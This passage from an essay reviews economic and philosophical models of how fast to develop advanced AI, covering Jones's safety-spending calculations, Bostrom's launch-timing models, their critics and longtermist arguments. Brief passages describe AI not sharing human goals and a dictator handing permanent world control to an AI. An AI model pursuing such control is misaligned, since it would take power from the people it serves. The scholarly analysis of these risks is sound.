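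Gan favours doing safety research first and then following the original development schedule. Because the company's computing power keeps growing, it can later match the original pace with a smaller share of that power and put the rest into safety. Under this policy, the probability of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, even when safety research is only just productive enough for the policy to meet the limits. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, and all of it over the first two. These numbers come from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from data. Gan's model adds to Houlden's a reason why the length of a pause matters less than what researchers achieve during it.

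### How much to spend on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much of its income society should spend on making it safer. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those infected or at risk. Jones uses this example to suggest that people will pay a lot to avoid risks of this size, though he does not claim that 4% was the right amount.

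The basic calculation is short. At \$10 million per life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth \$100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of American GDP per person (about \$85,000). Whether society should spend that much depends on how much safety the money buys. If $s$ is the share of income that people spend on reducing the risk, the best share satisfies

$$\frac{s}{1-s}=\text{effectiveness}\times\text{risk}\times\text{value of life}$$

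Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones first tries low values, with an effectiveness of 0.01 and a 1% risk. The value of a remaining life is 180 times annual consumption (\$10 million divided by \$56,000). Multiplying the three numbers gives 1.8%, so society should spend nearly 2% of GDP on reducing the risk.

The full model assumes that each additional dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before. In the baseline, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable half. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, about \$13,000 per American, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

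The baseline answer of 15.8% of GDP falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is half as large, or if a life is worth \$5 million instead of \$10 million. It falls to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. These figures ignore future generations. Counting just one future generation the size of today's population raises the baseline to 29.5%.

To allow for uncertainty, Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the other inputs. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. The average rose to 18.4% when he included one future generation, and to 20.7% when he excluded future people but let the initial risk be as high as 10%.

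Despite these averages, the best amount to spend was zero in a third of the main simulations, because the risk was tiny or spending hardly reduced it. Cutting the effectiveness of safety spending to a fifth of its baseline value is enough to make zero the best amount. Jones chose the range for effectiveness without any evidence about what a trillion dollars of safety research would achieve, so 8.1% is not a usable budget. The paper better supports a weaker claim, that people who care only about themselves could have good reason to pay for much more safety research. The published chapter keeps that conclusion and puts the worthwhile amount at 1% of GDP or more in most cases.

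### The value judgements in the inputs

The curvature of utility, or how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, is partly a fact about how people behave and partly a value judgement. Surveys and market data can show how much a rich person cares about another dollar, but a planner must still judge whether to use that number when deciding how much of humanity's future to risk for higher consumption.

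The value placed on being alive matters just as much. If Jones had valued a life at \$5 million, $v$ would be 3 today. With log utility and a 2% annual risk, society would then run the AI for 20 years instead of banning it, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction.

The value placed on a year of life also explains a huge disagreement between Jones and a similar paper by Growiec and Prettner. Both compare immediate extinction with permanently faster growth. With risk aversion of 2 and 10% growth, Jones accepts a risk of up to 4.9%, while Growiec and Prettner accept less than 0.001% at a 3% discount rate. Their results imply that a year of life is worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with 6 for Jones. They set utility to zero at the subsistence level, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that amount. This figure appears to be annual consumption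 in dollars, with subsistence set at one dollar a year. Such an extreme value of life makes their near-total rejection of risk hard to take literally. With risk aversion of 1.5, they accept a risk of about 0.28% at 30% growth, which is still far less than Jones accepts.

Jones is right that the choice of zero as the value of death is arbitrary. If death were valued at 100 and every year of life at 100 more than before, nothing would change. The value judgements are in how much better life is assumed to be than death, and in treating extinction as no worse than the loss of the lives it ends or prevents. Someone who thinks the end of art, science and every human project is an additional loss would have to add it separately.

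The simple model assumes that the population is fixed or changes at a rate that AI does not affect. Houlden shows that if running the AI also makes the population grow, and a planner counts each additional person as a gain, population growth directly offsets the risk. With 1% population growth and a 1% annual risk of extinction, the planner should never switch the AI off, even though extinction becomes almost certain in the long run. A planner who sees no gain in adding people would still reach Jones's original answer.

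The decision also depends on whose values are used. With $\gamma=2$, an American who consumes half the average values a year of life at 2.5 years of her own consumption, since $7\times0.5-1=2.5$. If the annual risk is 2%, she would want to run the AI for about five years, while someone on an average income would never switch it on. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, Jones says that poorer countries might accept more risk for this reason, and that AI entrepreneurs may be more willing to gamble than the average person.

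Companies may not follow such a rule even when doing so would serve their own interests. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that when the market is large enough, firms race to build AGI even though they expect achieving it to leave them worse off. Jones's planner has no competitors, so his rule can show that a gamble is bad but not how to stop people from taking it.

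O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, object to the pursuit of growth itself. They argue that developing advanced AI in an economy built around growth worsens social, environmental and existential risks, and they would rather aim for enough than for as much as possible. A high $\gamma$ captures part of this view, since it makes extra consumption nearly worthless to people who have plenty. But Jones's model takes growth and $\delta$ as separate inputs, so it does not capture the claim that pursuing growth increases $\delta$.

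Jones could accept nearly all of this. In the SIEPR article, he says that his results are neither predictions nor recommendations and that the models are meant to sharpen people's thinking. On this view, the method's purpose is to write down the value judgements. A minister who says that the benefits of AI outweigh its risks has also put a value on life and on growth, but nobody can check those values. Economists can also leave a judgement open, as Gan does by reporting the risk of catastrophe and the cost to customers without converting one into the other.

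This is a good reply to the complaint that the calculations contain values, and it also helps to show which disagreements matter. At a 2% annual risk, people who accept Jones's value of life don't need to agree on whether $\gamma$ is 1, 2 or 3, because the AI stays off in every case. If AI would halve the death rate, the choice between 2 and 3 again makes little difference, and they would do better to argue about whether medicine could halve it without AI.

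## The view that people now alive come first

Unlike Jones, who weighs consumption against survival, Bostrom leaves consumption out and asks when launching superintelligence would give people alive today the most years of life, or the most good years. His February 2026 working paper is the most detailed treatment of the view that people now alive come first. He adopts that view as one perspective among several and leaves the impersonal analysis for other work, so he works out what follows from the view without arguing that it is correct.

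### Surgery or Russian roulette

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that governments should ban the development of superintelligence. Bostrom replies that everyone now alive will die even if nobody builds it, most within a few decades. He thinks superintelligence could change that by curing diseases and reversing aging.

For this reason he compares AI development to heart surgery, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks death for nothing. A patient with severe coronary disease might live several more months without an operation, with a small risk of dying each day. The operation could kill her at once, but if it succeeds she gains many years. She might also wait for a better surgeon, but she could die first.

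The surgery analogy is a good answer to anyone who treats doing nothing as safe. It fits less well in that a patient chooses for herself, and her family lives on if she dies. Launching superintelligence would risk everyone's lives at once, including those of healthy 20-year-olds who would rather wait.

### Forty years against 1,400

The first model compares launching immediately with never launching. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, which is roughly world life expectancy at birth minus the median age. With it, he assumes that everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If $x$ is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

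$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40$$

This holds whenever $x$ is below about 97%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limit would be 98.6%.

The 97% figure depends almost entirely on a cure for aging. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%. The working paper calls it "clear" that people would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon, while the version on a discussion forum calls it "plausible". "Plausible" is the better word, since nobody has shown that even a superintelligence could give people 1,400 years of life.

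### How long to wait for safer AI

More time for research might make a launch safer. In the next model, each year of delay reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed proportion, but one person in forty dies during that year. The table gives the delay that maximizes life expectancy.

| Yearly cut in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today | 95% risk today |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
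| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The paper prints 14.3 years where this table has 31, but that looks like a copying error, because Bostrom's own formula gives 31.)

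Very slow and very fast progress both favor an early launch. Suppose the risk today is 50%. Nearly all the value in this model comes from the long life after a successful launch, so the best time to launch is roughly when people have the highest chance of reaching that life.

- If safety work cuts the risk by 1% a year, waiting a year lowers it only from 50% to 49.5%. Meanwhile 2.5% of people die, so the chance of reaching the long life falls from 50% to about 49%. It is better to launch now.
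- If safety work cuts the risk by 90% a year, the chance rises to 93% after one year and 95% after two. After three it is back to 93%, because there is hardly any risk left to remove and people are still dying.
- If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, the chance keeps rising for 9.4 years, but only to 64%.

In general, it is best to launch once the risk has fallen to

$$p^*=\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}$$

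where $m_0$ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), $m_1$ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400) and $r$ is the rate at which the risk declines. With a 10% yearly cut, $p^*$ is about 19%. People who started at 50% and people who started at 95% would wait for different lengths of time and then accept the same 19% chance of extinction.

The death rate in this model is too high for the next few decades. A rate of one in forty a year gives the right average lifespan, but it means that 22% of the people alive today would die within ten years. At 170,000 deaths a day, the real figure is about 8%. The model therefore makes waiting look much more harmful than it is. With the current death rate of about 0.8% a year, the best delay for a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year rises from 9 years to about 20, and the acceptable risk falls from 19% to about 6%. These figures overstate the case for waiting,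 because today's population will die faster as it ages. Under the model's other assumptions, the best delay is probably between 9 and 20 years.

### Discounting and a better life

The models so far give a year of life in the year 3000 the same weight as one in 2030. The next table starts from a 50% risk, adds a 3% yearly discount, and then adds the assumption that life after the launch is better than life now.

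| Yearly cut in risk | No discount | 3% discount | 3% discount, life twice as good | 3% discount, life ten times as good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Launch now | Never | Launch now | Launch now |
| 0.1% | Launch now | 142 years | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | 29 years | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 4.1 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 2.8 years |
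| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.4 years |

Discounting matters most when safety progress is slow. At a 3% discount rate, the 1,400 years people could gain are worth only about 33 years today, and the 40 years they already have are worth about 18. The possible gain is then less than twice the possible loss, so they should not launch while the risk is above 44%. If safety hardly improves, the risk takes a very long time to fall below that level, and a delay of 142 years is longer than anyone alive today will live.

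Bostrom concludes that long waits make sense only when the initial risk is very high and safety improves at an intermediate pace. His discounted results don't really support this, because their longest waits come with the slowest progress. He restores short delays by assuming that life after the launch is at least twice as good. That could be true, but the case for hurrying then depends on a guess about how much people would enjoy that life.

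However good life after the launch would be, it can justify launching immediately only up to some level of risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year and the discount rate is 3%, that limit is 34%, even for an infinitely good life. Above it, a short wait would do people more good by improving their chance of getting that life than harm by delaying it.

He also allows for people who value their first extra century more than their tenth. Most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. He uses a typical estimate of this caution from health economics, and still assumes a 3% discount and a life twice as good. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay rises from 6.7 to 8.4 years, and the risk at launch is still 21%.

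### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom expects a burst of safety progress once researchers have a finished system to study, followed by slower gains as they run out of easy problems. This is the basis for his slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing AGI quickly and then pausing before releasing it widely.

In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 10% a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, 10% a year for five more years and 2% a year after that. If the risk today is 20%, the best pause is 3.6 months. If it is 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years. In the 20% case, if society could also speed up development, it would do best to build AGI at once, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule.

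These pause lengths are less precise than they look. The two best pauses end after 0.3 and 1.3 years, exactly when he assumes that progress slows down. Many of his other results are 0.3, 1.3 or 6.3 years for the same reason. If the burst lasted three years instead of one, the best pause would often be longer. The model supports pausing while safety research is going well, but we can't use it to work out how long that will be.

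Two additions change these results. One is safety testing, which lets people launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. Testing does not always lower the risk at launch. In one scenario, it raises the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9% and shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2, because people who trust the tests are willing to launch earlier.

The other is medical progress without superintelligence. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would soon drop by 90%, waiting 50 years for a much safer launch would lead to fewer deaths than waiting ten years would today. Bostrom works out what would follow from such a breakthrough but does not estimate how likely it is. This is a serious gap because the case for hurrying depends on superintelligence being the only way for people now alive to escape aging.

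He also warns that a real pause could come too early, push research into secret or military projects, or turn into a permanent ban. He prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its own lead on safety work, because it ends when a competitor catches up. He thinks the leaders are only a few months ahead, so such a pause would be short.

### Whose interests get more weight

The old and the sick lose most from waiting, and Bostrom adds that the poor have less to lose if a launch fails. Many ethicists would give extra weight to the worst-off, a position called prioritarianism, and he argues that this favors an earlier launch.

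Someone could object that a person who has reached seventy has already had a full life, so the young deserve priority. Giving them priority would favor a much later launch. He replies that extra years in old age look unattractive mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't settle whether an 80-year-old's chance of living for centuries should count for more than a child's chance of reaching 80.

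### The claim that delay costs lives

People outside academia usually make the argument more bluntly. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that any slowing of AI will cause deaths that the technology could have prevented, and he called such deaths a form of murder. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) reports that the accelerationist known as Beff Jezos praised the working paper and said that slowing down is the greatest existential risk.

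Delaying advanced AI by a year may well lead to deaths that AI would have prevented. Even if AI could prevent every death from its first day, the delay would lead to at most 62 million deaths, or about 0.8% of the people alive. The delay would still save lives on balance if a year of safety work during that time lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. Nobody knows whether a year of safety work would lower it that much.

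The comparison with murder also counts against haste. Most people think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save them. If they are right, launching a system with a 19% chance of killing everyone is harder to defend than a delay with the same expected number of deaths.

### Killing 97% so that 3% can live for centuries

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in his models can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Suppose, then, that a launch were certain to kill 97% of people, chosen at random, and to give the other 3% another 1,400 years. Average remaining life expectancy would be 42 years, slightly above the current 40. The launch would therefore count as an improvement under the first model, although almost everyone would call it an atrocity.

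Bostrom answers that the model was meant to show only that life expectancy rises, not that a 97% risk is acceptable, and his later models add some of what it leaves out. He also suggests that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology progress, even if the results are the same. The lottery would also leave survivors and victims with very unequal lives, which some people consider bad in itself.

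The first answer is fair, but the problem remains at lower risks, because a 19% chance of extinction gives the same life expectancy as killing 19% of the population for certain. The other answers are weaker. People who launch a system they think has a one-in-five chance of killing everyone are doing more than letting technology progress. The gamble avoids inequality in the bad case only because nobody survives. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations has a reason to think the gamble is worse than the lottery, because the lottery leaves 240 million people who could have children.

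### What living people care about

Many people now alive care more about their children than about reaching the age of 1,000, and most would hate for humanity to end.

Bostrom agrees that people have such preferences. Grandparents who care about their grandchildren may want a later launch, but people who care about their aging parents may want an earlier one. He thinks these preferences roughly cancel out. He says the wish for the world not to end belongs in the analysis of existential risk that he set aside.

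The first reply is reasonable for relatives who are already alive. But hardly anyone wants the world to end, so opposing preferences don't cancel out the wish for humanity to continue. Existing people hold that wish, so putting them first gives no obvious reason to leave it for later.

Even a mild preference of this kind would change the results a lot. With a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, and no discounting, launching after 9.4 years gives people the longest expected lives, about 910 years. The chance of extinction is then 19%. If people would give up a tenth of those years to make humanity's survival more likely, they could wait almost 20 years, and the chance of extinction would fall to about 6%.

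### Haggstrom's objections

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom criticizes Bostrom's paper more harshly, though he credits Bostrom as a major influence on his views about AI. He calls the paper's statement that it covers only one perspective a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom publish a case for rushing and then say he was only calculating what one view implies. Haggstrom thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to study first, especially if superintelligence might arrive before they study the rest.

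He is also appalled that some of the results favor launching immediately at a 95% risk. In the undiscounted table, this happens only if waiting never makes AI safer. If waiting cuts the risk by 10% a year, the best delay is 15.5 years.

He also complains that the paper puts people's wellbeing before their actual preferences and does not mention consent. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of being killed by AI for a chance to live to 1,000. Overruling them for their own good would be paternalism, and he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches.

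Bostrom does not seem to have answered him directly, but he has responded to similar criticism on the forum. He says he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct or that he accepts it all things considered. In his view, it may be one part of a more complicated ethics, and studying the parts separately can help. On consent, he points out that a patient who decides about her own surgery can still benefit from someone else's analysis of the risks. An analysis of AI timing can likewise be useful whoever makes the decision.

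This is a good defense of doing the research, but a less convincing one of how he presents it. He writes in the paper that it implies no particular policy, but then offers "swift to harbor, slow to berth" as a possible practical upshot, which developers could easily take as advice to hurry. When a reader predicted that people would quote the paper misleadingly, he agreed that this was plausible. Beff Jezos's praise suggests it has already happened.

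### What the view leaves out

These calculations leave out even the children born during the delay. If the best delay is 9.4 years, the oldest of them will be nine at launch, and a failure would kill them too, but the 19% figure does not include their deaths. A wider person-affecting view would count the children who will be born whatever the launch date, although the non-identity problem makes it hard to say which children those are.

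Bostrom also sets aside the moral status of digital minds and other questions he considers important but harder to analyze. The worst outcome in his models is death, so they cannot represent a launch that leaves people alive under a permanent tyranny.

Self-interest alone can greatly change how much risk is acceptable. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder 2021) found that it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, but that people who care about their own survival should be willing to accept larger risks. Bostrom's own work supports the same conclusion. In 2003 he argued that, on an impersonal view, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made an existential catastrophe less likely.

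An earlier generation could have used the same reasoning. If people in 1800 had been offered a 10% chance of living for 1,400 years and a 90% chance of extinction, then under the first model, they should have accepted. People alive today would probably not approve of that choice.

Researchers can study one view at a time without believing it. But if a government uses the results to set a launch date, it has decided that people not yet born do not count, and no fact about medicine or safety research could justify that decision by itself. Bostrom points out that governments already give little weight to people who might live in the distant future, and often not much to foreigners either. His assumption may therefore describe politics more realistically, but it is still a value choice, as counting everyone who might ever live would be.

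## The longtermist view: future generations dominate the choice

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which became a founding text of longtermism, Bostrom calculated that, on an impersonal view, lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

The article begins with an apparent argument for haste. Bostrom estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about $10^{13}$ stars, and that 10 billion people might live around each one. For every second humanity delays settling these stars, more than 10 trillion people who could have had good lives never exist. If computers could run conscious minds, the loss would be about $10^{29}$ lives a second.

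Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last for years or decades. Such a delay would lose a tiny part of the future compared with an existential catastrophe, which would lose nearly all of it. If the future lasts a billion years, cutting the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to about 10 million years. Bostrom concludes that anyone who wants to maximize wellbeing should put safety ahead of speed whenever the two conflict.

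### The argument and its premises

Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, sets out the general argument, which he takes from William MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*:

1. People in the distant future matter morally no less than people alive now.
2. The expected number of people in the far future is much greater than the number alive now.
3. People alive now can affect those future lives.
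4. So people alive now ought to promote the value of the far future.

This makes the far future one important priority among others. Strong longtermism goes further and treats effects on the far future as the most important feature of what we do today. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend this view by comparing ways to spend money. Their benchmark is malaria bednets, which save a life for about \$4,000, or 0.025 lives per \$100. They then estimate how many future lives \$100 would save if society spent it on reducing the risk of extinction or something equally bad.

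| Expected number of future lives | AI safety | Preventing pandemics | Detecting asteroids |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10^{14}$ | 100 | 0.02 | 0.00003 |
| $10^{18}$ | 1 million | 200 | 0.3 |
| $10^{24}$ | 1 trillion | 200 million | 300,000 |

The lowest estimate is based on the assumption that humanity stays on Earth for another million years, with 10 billion lives per century. The others give some weight to space settlement or conscious computers. On the lowest estimate, only AI safety does better than bednets, and Greaves and MacAskill admit that they have no hard quantitative evidence for the AI figure. They assume a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and guess that \$1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes.

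The guess about spending could be very wrong without changing the result. At 100 lives per \$100, AI safety spending does 4,000 times as well as bednets, so it would still come out ahead if it achieved a thousandth of the assumed benefit. The comparison is more vulnerable to doubts about whether $10^{14}$ people will ever live.

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in six. He thinks the largest risk is AI that does not share human goals, which he puts at about one in ten. Ord thinks the danger is unusually high now because humanity's power has grown faster than its wisdom. If people get through this period, he expects they could reduce the risk and keep it low.

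### What a year's delay costs

Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate of future lives is enough to compare safety with speed. It assumes ten billion lives a century, or 100 million a year. Suppose that building advanced AI a year later shortens humanity's future by a full year, so that 100 million fewer people ever live.

- Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point gains $10^{14}\times10^{-8}$, or 1 million lives. That would justify a delay of about four days.
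- Lowering it by one ten-thousandth of a percentage point gains 100 million lives, which would justify a delay of a year.

If only people now alive count, a year of safety work might have to lower the risk by as much as 0.8 percentage points to be worthwhile. On the longtermist view, it has to lower the risk by only 0.0001 points, 8,000 times less. The size of the population doesn't affect this threshold. If humanity would last $T$ years at a constant size, a year's delay removes $1/T$ of the future, whether 10 billion people live in each century or 10 trillion.

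The assumption that a year's delay loses a whole year is probably too harsh, since people go on living while they wait. Ord argues in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay for the research organization Forethought, that the loss depends on what eventually ends humanity. If the end comes on a fixed date, such as when the sun burns out, a year's delay replaces a year of the best future life with another year of life as it is now. If humanity dies from something it invents, slower progress also postpones the invention, so people get an extra year of present-day life and lose nothing. Ord does not say which is more likely.

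Ord develops the comparison in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, a chapter of Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad's *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), which collects work by supporters and critics. He draws the value of humanity at each moment as a curve and treats the area under it as the value of the whole future. Reaching every milestone a year earlier shifts the curve slightly, and the gain does not grow with the length of the future. Preventing an existential catastrophe saves all the area under the curve that would have followed.

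However, the simple calculation leaves out the other dangers that continue during a delay, which longtermists should also care about. If AI accounts for a one-in-ten risk within Ord's total of one in six, the other dangers add up to about one in fifteen over a century, or roughly 0.07 percentage points a year. If a successful AI would end all those dangers at once, a year's delay would have to lower the risk from AI by more than 0.07 points to reduce the total risk, which is 700 times the threshold above. A pause that made war or a permanent ban on AI more likely would have to lower the risk from AI even further. So longtermism favors whatever makes the total risk lowest, and longtermists who disagree about the facts can disagree about a pause.

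### From what is best to what we ought to do

Parents might do the most good by giving their daughter's college fund to charity, but most people think the parents are allowed to keep it. For this reason, Greaves and MacAskill make one argument about which options are best and another about which ones people ought to choose.

Greaves and MacAskill connect the two with what they call the stakes-sensitivity argument. They argue that people ought to choose an option close to the best when a great deal is at stake, no serious moral prohibition forbids it and the personal sacrifice is fairly small. They think the most important decisions today meet these conditions. They point out that in wartime people accept duties that would otherwise be too much to ask.

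The paper's examples are donations, careers and public spending, and holding back AI for ten years is a harder case. Waiting would not require anyone to break a serious moral rule, but someone with a fatal disease might lose her life, which is not a small sacrifice. A footnote concedes that the everyday duties the paper cites, such as voting or fighting in a war, do not involve giving up the chance to save many identified people.

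Karri Heikkinen objects that strong longtermism conflicts with moral views that limit how far small benefits to many people can add up. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million gives each possible future person only a tiny benefit. On some of these views, no number of such benefits could outweigh a patient's claim to be saved. Greaves and MacAskill reply that we sometimes think a soldier or voter has a duty to act, even though one person's action makes only a tiny difference to anyone else.

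In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen asks whether the non-identity problem blocks the step from what is best to what we ought to do. Greaves and MacAskill reply that governments clearly ought to fight climate change, even though climate policy changes who will be born. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks we owe future people nothing, but it doesn't establish that future people's interests should dominate.

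As a compromise, Floris argues that people in the distant future already have rights against us, because we can expect them to exist, but that these rights are weaker than those of people alive now. On his account, a generation that chooses trivial comforts over protecting people who will live 2,000 years later wrongs them immediately, even if someone else repairs the damage before they are born. A reckless AI launch that happened to go well would presumably wrong future people in the same way. His view is compatible with making the far future a key priority but not with strong longtermism. Whether future people's rights outweigh those of patients waiting for a cure depends on how much weaker they are.

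### Better futures and the long reflection

The calculations so far assume that survival guarantees a good future. In *Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series, MacAskill argues that longtermists have paid too little attention to how good the future will be if humanity survives. He models the expected value of the future as the chance of survival multiplied by the value of the future if we survive.

In his illustration, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, but if it survives, its future is 10% as good as the best one it could realistically achieve. The expected value is 0.08. Removing all risk to survival would raise it to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making the future as good as possible without changing the risk would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large.

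Both percentages are invented, and they compare only the size of the two problems, not how easy they are to solve. Still, he and his co-author Fin Moorhouse give a reason to think the second percentage could be low. A civilization could be rich, peaceful and free by ordinary standards and still lose most of its possible value through a single moral mistake, just as past societies kept slaves without seeing much wrong with it. Heather Browning and Walter Veit suggest that such a mistake might involve animals. In Tremlett's *Summary thread* (2025), where contributors to *Essays on Longtermism* summarize their chapters, they argue that animals could dominate the moral calculation because there are so many of them. If that is right, a prosperous future that carried factory farming to other planets might be terrible.

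The success of an advanced AI launch depends on whose values the AI follows and who controls it, as well as on whether humanity survives. Greaves and MacAskill describe a dictator who uses superintelligence to take over the world and then hands power to an AI that shares his goals. Billions of people might live under that AI for as long as civilization lasts. A government could eliminate the risk of extinction and still do little to prevent this outcome.

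Ord and MacAskill have proposed a "long reflection" to avoid such mistakes. Once humanity had made itself reasonably safe, it would spend a long time, perhaps centuries, working out what a good future would be before doing anything irrevocable. On the million-year estimate, a thousand years of reflection would mean losing at most 0.1% of the future. If it raised the value of the rest from 10% of the best possible to 11%, the gain would be about 100 times the loss.

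The economist Robin Hanson called the long reflection a bad idea in 2021 because someone would have to stop everyone else from taking irrevocable steps for centuries, and an authority strong enough to do that would itself be dangerous. He also worried that a long worldwide discussion would produce conformity rather than wisdom. MacAskill doubts that a full long reflection is likely and would settle for a world that keeps exploring different moral views. Hanson's objection is strong against a worldwide ban lasting centuries but much weaker against waiting a few years before giving an AI system powers that nobody could take back.

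### If the danger never passes

Philosopher David Thorstad argues that longtermists who think the world is very dangerous have undermined their own case. In *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils* (2022), he starts with a model in which every century has the same value and the same risk $r$ of catastrophe. The expected number of centuries that humanity survives, counting this one, is

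$$(1-r)+(1-r)^2+(1-r)^3+\dots=\frac{1-r}{r}$$

At a extinction risk of 20% a century, humanity can expect to survive four more centuries on average. If people halve the risk this century and it then returns to 20%, the average rises to 4.5. The gain is half a century, or 5 billion lives at 10 billion a century. Multiplying the same 10-point cut by $10^{14}$ lives would give 10 trillion, 2,000 times as many. The estimates differ because people who survive this century will probably die out in one of the next few anyway if the risk returns to 20%.

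The result also makes waiting look less attractive. At a constant 20% risk per century, lowering this century's risk by one percentage point adds about five years to the expected future. A one-year delay would therefore have to lower the risk by 0.2 points to be worthwhile, rather than 0.0001. That is about a quarter of the 0.8 points required when only people now alive count.

Longtermists can answer this objection by supposing that the present danger is temporary. If the risk drops to 0.01% per century once this century is over, every percentage point of risk removed now adds an expected 100 centuries to humanity's future. Thorstad accepts this but thinks the risk would have to fall very far and quite soon, and he finds the usual reasons for expecting that weak. Space settlement, for example, would take too long to protect anyone from the dangers of the next few centuries.

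Longtermists could also reply that nobody has to be confident humanity will last that long. A 0.1% chance that it lasts a billion years at 10 billion lives a century is enough to give $10^{14}$ expected lives. This reply works if people use expected value, but it makes the case for safety depend mostly on a one-in-a-thousand possibility. Thorstad's result doesn't refute longtermism, but it does show that pointing out how dangerous the world is isn't enough to support it.

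Another challenge comes from Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden in *Essays on Longtermism*. They compare the share of future lives that a catastrophe would destroy with the share of current lives. Extinction destroys 100% of both, for a ratio of 1. If a disaster kills 10% of people and the population never recovers, it also destroys 10% of future lives, and the ratio is again 1. Preventing extinction therefore does more good per current life at risk only if the population would partly recover from smaller disasters. (Their summary in Tremlett's thread gets the direction of the ratio wrong at one point, but the conclusion follows.)

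Longtermists usually take that recovery for granted. Alexandrie and Eden look at three economic models of how many children people have. If a disaster kills people but leaves buildings and machines intact, only one of the models clearly predicts a recovery. If it destroys people, capital and natural resources in equal proportions, none of them do. Few disasters would destroy farmland as thoroughly as they killed people, so the second case may be rare. The argument affects which catastrophes to prevent first, but it isn't a reason to hurry, because an AI disaster that killed 10% of people might also matter for the whole future.

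### Tiny chances of vast value

Suppose you can either save a thousand people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives in expectation, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand people you could have saved will die. Critics call it fanatical to base a choice on such tiny chances, and Greaves and MacAskill consider this one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail.

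Letting tiny chances of enormous prizes decide a choice seems unreasonable, but it is hard to avoid. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine a series of gambles, each slightly less likely to pay off than the one before but with a far bigger prize. Someone who starts with the safe option and never accepts the last gamble must refuse one of the steps. She then has to say that no prize, however large, could make up for a very small drop in the probability of winning, which also seems unreasonable. Greaves and MacAskill tentatively accept letting the tiny chances decide, but they say that research on the alternatives has barely begun.

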